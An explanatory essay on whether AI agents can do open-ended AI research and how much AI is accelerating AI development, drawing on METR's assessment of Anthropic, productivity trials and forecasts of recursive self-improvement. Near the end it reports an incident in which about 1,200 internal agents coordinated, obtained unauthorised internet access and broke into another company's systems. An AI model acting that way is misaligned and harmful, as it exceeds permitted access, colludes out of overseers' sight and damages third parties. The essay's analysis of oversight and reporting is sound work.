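*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no fixed score. It used the central questions of two papers that separate teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model use, and more money for experiments. The original teams then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

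Both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They had run hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, which most of the study's co-authors had not expected. Their first hypotheses were also good and resembled those the human teams had started with.

The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which one human grader called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents regularly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither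 started over, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this design. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The study covered only two questions. The core team was already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The co-authors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or reasoned badly. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to one model or its software.

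AI-written papers have sometimes done better in blind peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper. One of three papers from a version of the system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. This is weak evidence, because workshops have a lower standard and conference reviewing is close to random for many papers. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

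Agents that choose their own questions do no better. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) described an agent that wrote five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard but gave them low marks for novelty. The newest models also fall short of skilled staff on less ambitious work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

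The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They were right about engineering, but the agents of 2026 had little difficulty thinking of reasonable hypotheses. The agents were much worse at judging which hypotheses deserved a proper test, and at finding a new approach when the first ones failed.

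### Safety research with and without a score

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents doing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents looked for ways to make small open models less prone to ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

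This is the strongest evidence that machines can already come up with better ideas than people in part of AI research. It is possible because the failures are well characterised, a condition included in the title. For sycophancy, someone had already worked out what counts and how to measure it. Small models also make it quick to test whether a method works. In an earlier study of automated alignment research, Anthropic used models so small that each training run took less than two hours.

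Results are weaker when there is no measurement to score ideas against. In the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which a model reads pairs of proposals for safety research and picks the better one. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 19 times in 20, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* Two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

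Even the human figure is only 77 percent, so experts often disagree about which proposal is better. Some of the labels may be wrong, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to check. But newer models did not agree with the experts more often than older ones, as they should have if models had been getting much better at this kind of judgement.

### Whether the gap is growing

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap exists, but it is harder to say whether it is growing, because only performance on verifiable tasks has a good record over time. In mathematics, models went from helping experts to settling famous conjectures in little more than a year. For open-ended tasks, Kirgis and colleagues ran their test in a single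 summer, and TASTE has only 92 questions. Owen and Bye believe that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have, which suggests that performance on open-ended tasks is rising too, from a low level.

The division between checkable and open-ended research also shifts, because each good new measurement makes some open-ended research checkable. A few specialists used to judge whether a proof was correct, and now a computer can check a proof written in Lean. Chen and colleagues' agents could work on deception because researchers had found a way to measure it. Devising the measurement is itself research, and often the hardest part, since a bad one rewards the wrong thing.

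In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI self-improvement to progress rapidly where the signal is clear, such as in making AI systems more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress. Their view fits Tadepalli's model, in which efficiency gains soon reach a ceiling unless AI also takes over new kinds of task. It fits less well with how quickly machines became able to do mathematics unaided. A proof also requires choosing an approach and abandoning it when it fails, which are the skills that Kirgis and colleagues found missing. Models may have learned these skills only where a check afterwards showed whether they had chosen well.

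### What a laboratory can buy

Computing and human ideas are clearly equivalent in the weakest of the three possible senses. Some amount of computing can produce some ideas in every field described here, including open-ended AI research, where the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and a few of their minor findings interested the human experts.

Computing is also probably cheaper than salaries on some problems whose answers can be checked reliably. Anthropic spent $100,000 and part of a researcher's week to find an attack that two years of expert review had missed. The price per success depends on how many similar projects fail. If nine out of ten found nothing, each success would cost about $1 million, which might still be good value for a weakness in a future standard. Checking adds to the price, and for the AES attack it took several hundred hours of skilled work. In open-ended research,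 the price per success can't be meaningfully calculated yet, because the agents spent thousands of dollars and produced no paper that the experts would accept.

In each of these fields, some research tasks still need people. People chose HAWK as a target, persuaded a model that AES was worth attacking, wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluators and posed the conjecture. Premise 3 is therefore still true if research ability means being able to do the whole job, but it is false for much of mathematics, cryptography and programming if research ability means only producing new ideas that prove useful.

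An AI laboratory can already use computing to find faster kernels, better training recipes for small models and fixes for faults it knows how to measure, but it can't yet use computing to judge reliably which new training method deserves a month on its largest machines. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended work. If most of it consists of improving results on known measures, machines could greatly speed up AI development before they can judge a research proposal.

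## How much AI is speeding up AI research

If machines can take over much of AI development before they can judge a research proposal, AI companies should already be moving faster. The strong version of the chicken-and-egg argument implies that they can't be moving faster yet, because no AI system surpasses the best researchers. People who try to settle this often confuse three measures: the time AI saves on a task, the useful output of each researcher, and how fast the models improve.

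The time AI saves on a task can differ greatly from how much it increases a researcher's output or speeds up AI progress. Suppose a researcher needs five hours to build an interactive chart of her results, and AI cuts this to one hour, saving 80 percent of the time. Because charts are now easier to make, she builds five a month instead of one. She spends as long on charts as before, and her output has risen only by the value of the four extra charts, which may be very little. Even if her research does get better, the company's models won't improve any faster if her experiments are still waiting for computers.

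### Timing programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it best, making the comparison unfair.

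Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, but the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. This gap is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. The result is much weaker evidence about AI research in late 2026, because the programmers were using early tools to maintain software they knew well, not training models.

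METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers now took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

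When programmers keep tasks out of a trial, the trial can miss most of the speed-up from AI. For example, a programmer might have three tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, and seven that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. AI saves 75 percent of the total time, but if the programmer keeps the three long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR concluded that the study design no longer gave a reliable signal and started to change it.

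### From lines of code to useful research

Anthropic's figures are far larger, but they measure something else. Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself* divides the history of the company's work into stages. Until 2023, people wrote the code themselves. Then they copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files. Agents can now run code and hand over hours of work to other agents. A possible last stage, in which agents build and train models themselves, has no date. Favaro and Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for that stage, so by their definition it has not begun, even though AI already does much of the work.

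In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI does not help with the other half, and that the two kinds of work can partly replace each other. In the simplest version of his model, output per researcher rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

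Total output rises by a factor of roughly 2.8 to 3.1 whether coding and other work are hard or easy to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers move most of their time out of coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to produce eight times the code. If they are easy to substitute, researchers code nearly all the time, and each hour of coding is only about four times as productive.

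The weak point in Kwa's estimates is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the useful increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimates fall to around 2. He doubts that wordier code explains much more of the increase than that, because code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of it. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and says that others at METR disagree.

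Survey answers can also overstate how much AI helps. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

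In March 2026, the median estimate from Anthropic's staff was that AI made them 4 times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, Redwood Research asks Anthropic to explain what the question was and how long people spent answering it. By October, staff with access to the company's best internal model put the figure at about 12 in informal polls on its chat system, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* was much lower, putting the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times some weeks later.

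Even an accurate figure for output per researcher would overstate the effect on the whole company, because research also needs computing. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45. With computing unchanged, the formula gives these results.

| Rise in output per researcher | Rise in the pace of research |
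|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 2.8 times (Kwa's simplest estimate) | 1.8 times |
| 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's March survey) | 2.1 times |
| 12 times (Anthropic's October polls) | 3.9 times |

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. If the formula is about right, the March survey's estimate was too high, since a fourfold gain would have doubled the pace. The exponents are guesses, so the table is mainly useful for showing how the amount of code can rise eightfold while the pace of progress less than doubles.

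### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, measures the progress of the models directly. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29. It saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and analyses of how much particular people contributed to progress. It also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the assessment's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

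The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

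The estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. An earlier Anthropic document estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, and including newer, unreleased models raised that figure. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It reached this estimate partly by elimination, and is confident that training compute was not the cause because it had not grown any faster than before. Interviews and surveys were also consistent with a doubling due to AI, but METR treated the chat polls as very weak evidence, since people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's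 work does not speed up the whole company equally. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

According to a German translation of METR's text at uncutnews.ch, the team thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing amounts of computing. Most of the team came to accept that there was one after seeing the internal data, though they still disagreed among themselves.

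The public cannot repeat that exercise. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which they did. It acknowledges that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than they should have to. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, and said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

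The index could overstate or understate progress. It consists of tasks that are easy to verify, on which AI has improved most, so progress on other work may be slower. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. But the index can also miss progress that matters for research. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an internal model scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. On the index, the internal model was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of progress.

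This evidence is enough to reject the strong conclusion, even though the size of the effect is uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and rarely makes contributions by itself, and McCandlish says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, the results did not match a recent human method. If research were only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused just half of that gain, AI that does not surpass the best researchers would still be making research about 15 percent faster. The strong conclusion could hold only if nearly all of the gain came from something else.

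### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which Kwa treats as a doubling of the company's pace. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The company had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement. METR compared the public report with internal data and said that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

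Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment and thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. In his November 5 statement, McCandlish left the question to a later report, in which the company would analyze its own pace and say where it stands against its safety policy.

METR's own figures leave the answer in doubt. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its starting level, just short of a doubling. That matches Kwa's estimate, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Kwa compared the present with years when people had almost no help from AI, whereas METR's starting period already included chatbots and early coding agents.

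OpenAI has published less data that can be compared with these figures. It says that practically every part of the company uses AI, and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. According to The Indian Express, it also says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. In its own tests, GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers at the company can solve in hours or days. Widespread use does not show how much faster research has become, since the programmers in METR's first trial worked more slowly when they used AI. Tadepalli complains that each developer reports different statistics and that there is no agreed measure.

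### Separating AI's help from people and computers

AI companies have also been hiring staff and buying computers, so some of their progress would have happened without AI's help. In Kwa's example, a company has eight times as much computing power after two years, and AI multiplies output per researcher by 3.5. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go about five times as fast. AI would account for only a doubling, and the extra computing power for the rest.

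However, steady growth in computing cannot by itself explain an acceleration. Suppose a company doubles its staff and computing every year and its models gain 10 points a year. If it doubles them again the next year but the models gain 20 points, something else must have changed. If it instead quadruples its staff and computing that year, the increase might explain the faster progress without any help from AI. METR's finding about the computing used for training therefore matters, but it does not by itself rule out faster hiring or more computing for experiments.

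Rising revenue makes it harder to separate the causes of the acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If that revenue pays for more computers and staff, AI is still part of the cause, but the acceleration would end if that spending stopped growing.

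A new training method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started building reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That acceleration was about as large as the one METR found, and it came before agents were doing much research. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it includes most of the faster trend, but another new method could have had a similar effect in 2025.

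The best test would be to take AI away from some research teams at random and see how much they slowed down. No company is likely to do this for long, and METR found it hard to recruit people willing to work without AI for its trials. An easier test would be to see whether progress speeds up soon after a company gives its staff a better internal model, and whether it speeds up most in the work that the model does well. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish three kinds of data: how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The spending figures would help show whether a company's AI agents get more done because they are better researchers or only because the company runs more of them, in which case the gain depends on buying computers.

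### From a doubling to a forecast

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about several possible ones during the assessment and is not confident in this finding. The doubling also does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because nobody has run AI research with staff and computing power held constant.

Many people nevertheless moved their forecasts earlier after the assessment, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks the speed-up in AI research is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He changed his own forecast only slightly, because he had already made large changes. Others had expected a much smaller speed-up, including Greenblatt, who had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

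Forecasts of this kind often extrapolate the share of work that AI does alone. Anthropic reported that AI did 1 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. If the share had kept growing at the same exponential rate, it would have reached 100 percent by about October, when staff were still telling METR that AI mostly assisted them. So its growth must already have slowed, as it has to when a share approaches 100 percent. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data more cautiously and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

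Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked on economic models of AI, expects a much longer wait. He argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that progress in AI software depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers, so much more AI labour would not be enough on its own. Cunningham and colleagues also cite his work on another possible limit, a shortage of good data.

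These forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. AI could replace AI researchers in 2027 and still take many years to automate nursing or construction. The forecasts also depend on what a faster pace at one company implies. If AI has raised the pace by about 1.8 times while people still make the key decisions, the unautomated tasks could soon prevent further speedup, or AI could take over those tasks quickly enough for the pace to keep rising. The doubling is consistent with both outcomes. The forecasts with short timelines also rely heavily on the same data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than their number suggests. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa used a simple model as recently as February 2026 to predict that AI research would be 99 percent automated in about 2032.

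### Warning, and who receives it

Gradual acceleration can serve as a warning, but only if people look for it before AI can replace researchers. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. The strong conclusion is dangerous in practice because a company that watched only for an AI able to do a researcher's whole job would see no reason for concern even if its pace of progress doubled.

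Governments may have little time to respond. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast AI could progress after full automation, using estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. If the return stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, stress that the evidence is preliminary. They argue that governments should prepare responses in advance and act on them as evidence comes in.

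Most of that evidence is inside the companies, which use their best models internally before releasing them. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify what companies must report. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and whether limited computing, limited data or slow experiments hold progress back. They also want companies to report how they decide to give AI more research work, how people supervise it, and what goes wrong. In one incident they describe, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated, got unauthorised internet access and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

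Outside access is already growing. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The METR employees may publish assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, which can include some details of how its models work. The arrangement is voluntary and involves only one AI company.

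McCandlish's worry about helping competitors is a reasonable objection to publishing everything, since evidence of what speeds up research could help other laboratories speed up theirs. It is a weaker objection to the reports Chan and colleagues propose, which would go to governments and independent auditors. An auditor could check whether staff, computing or AI caused a doubling without telling a rival laboratory how to achieve one.
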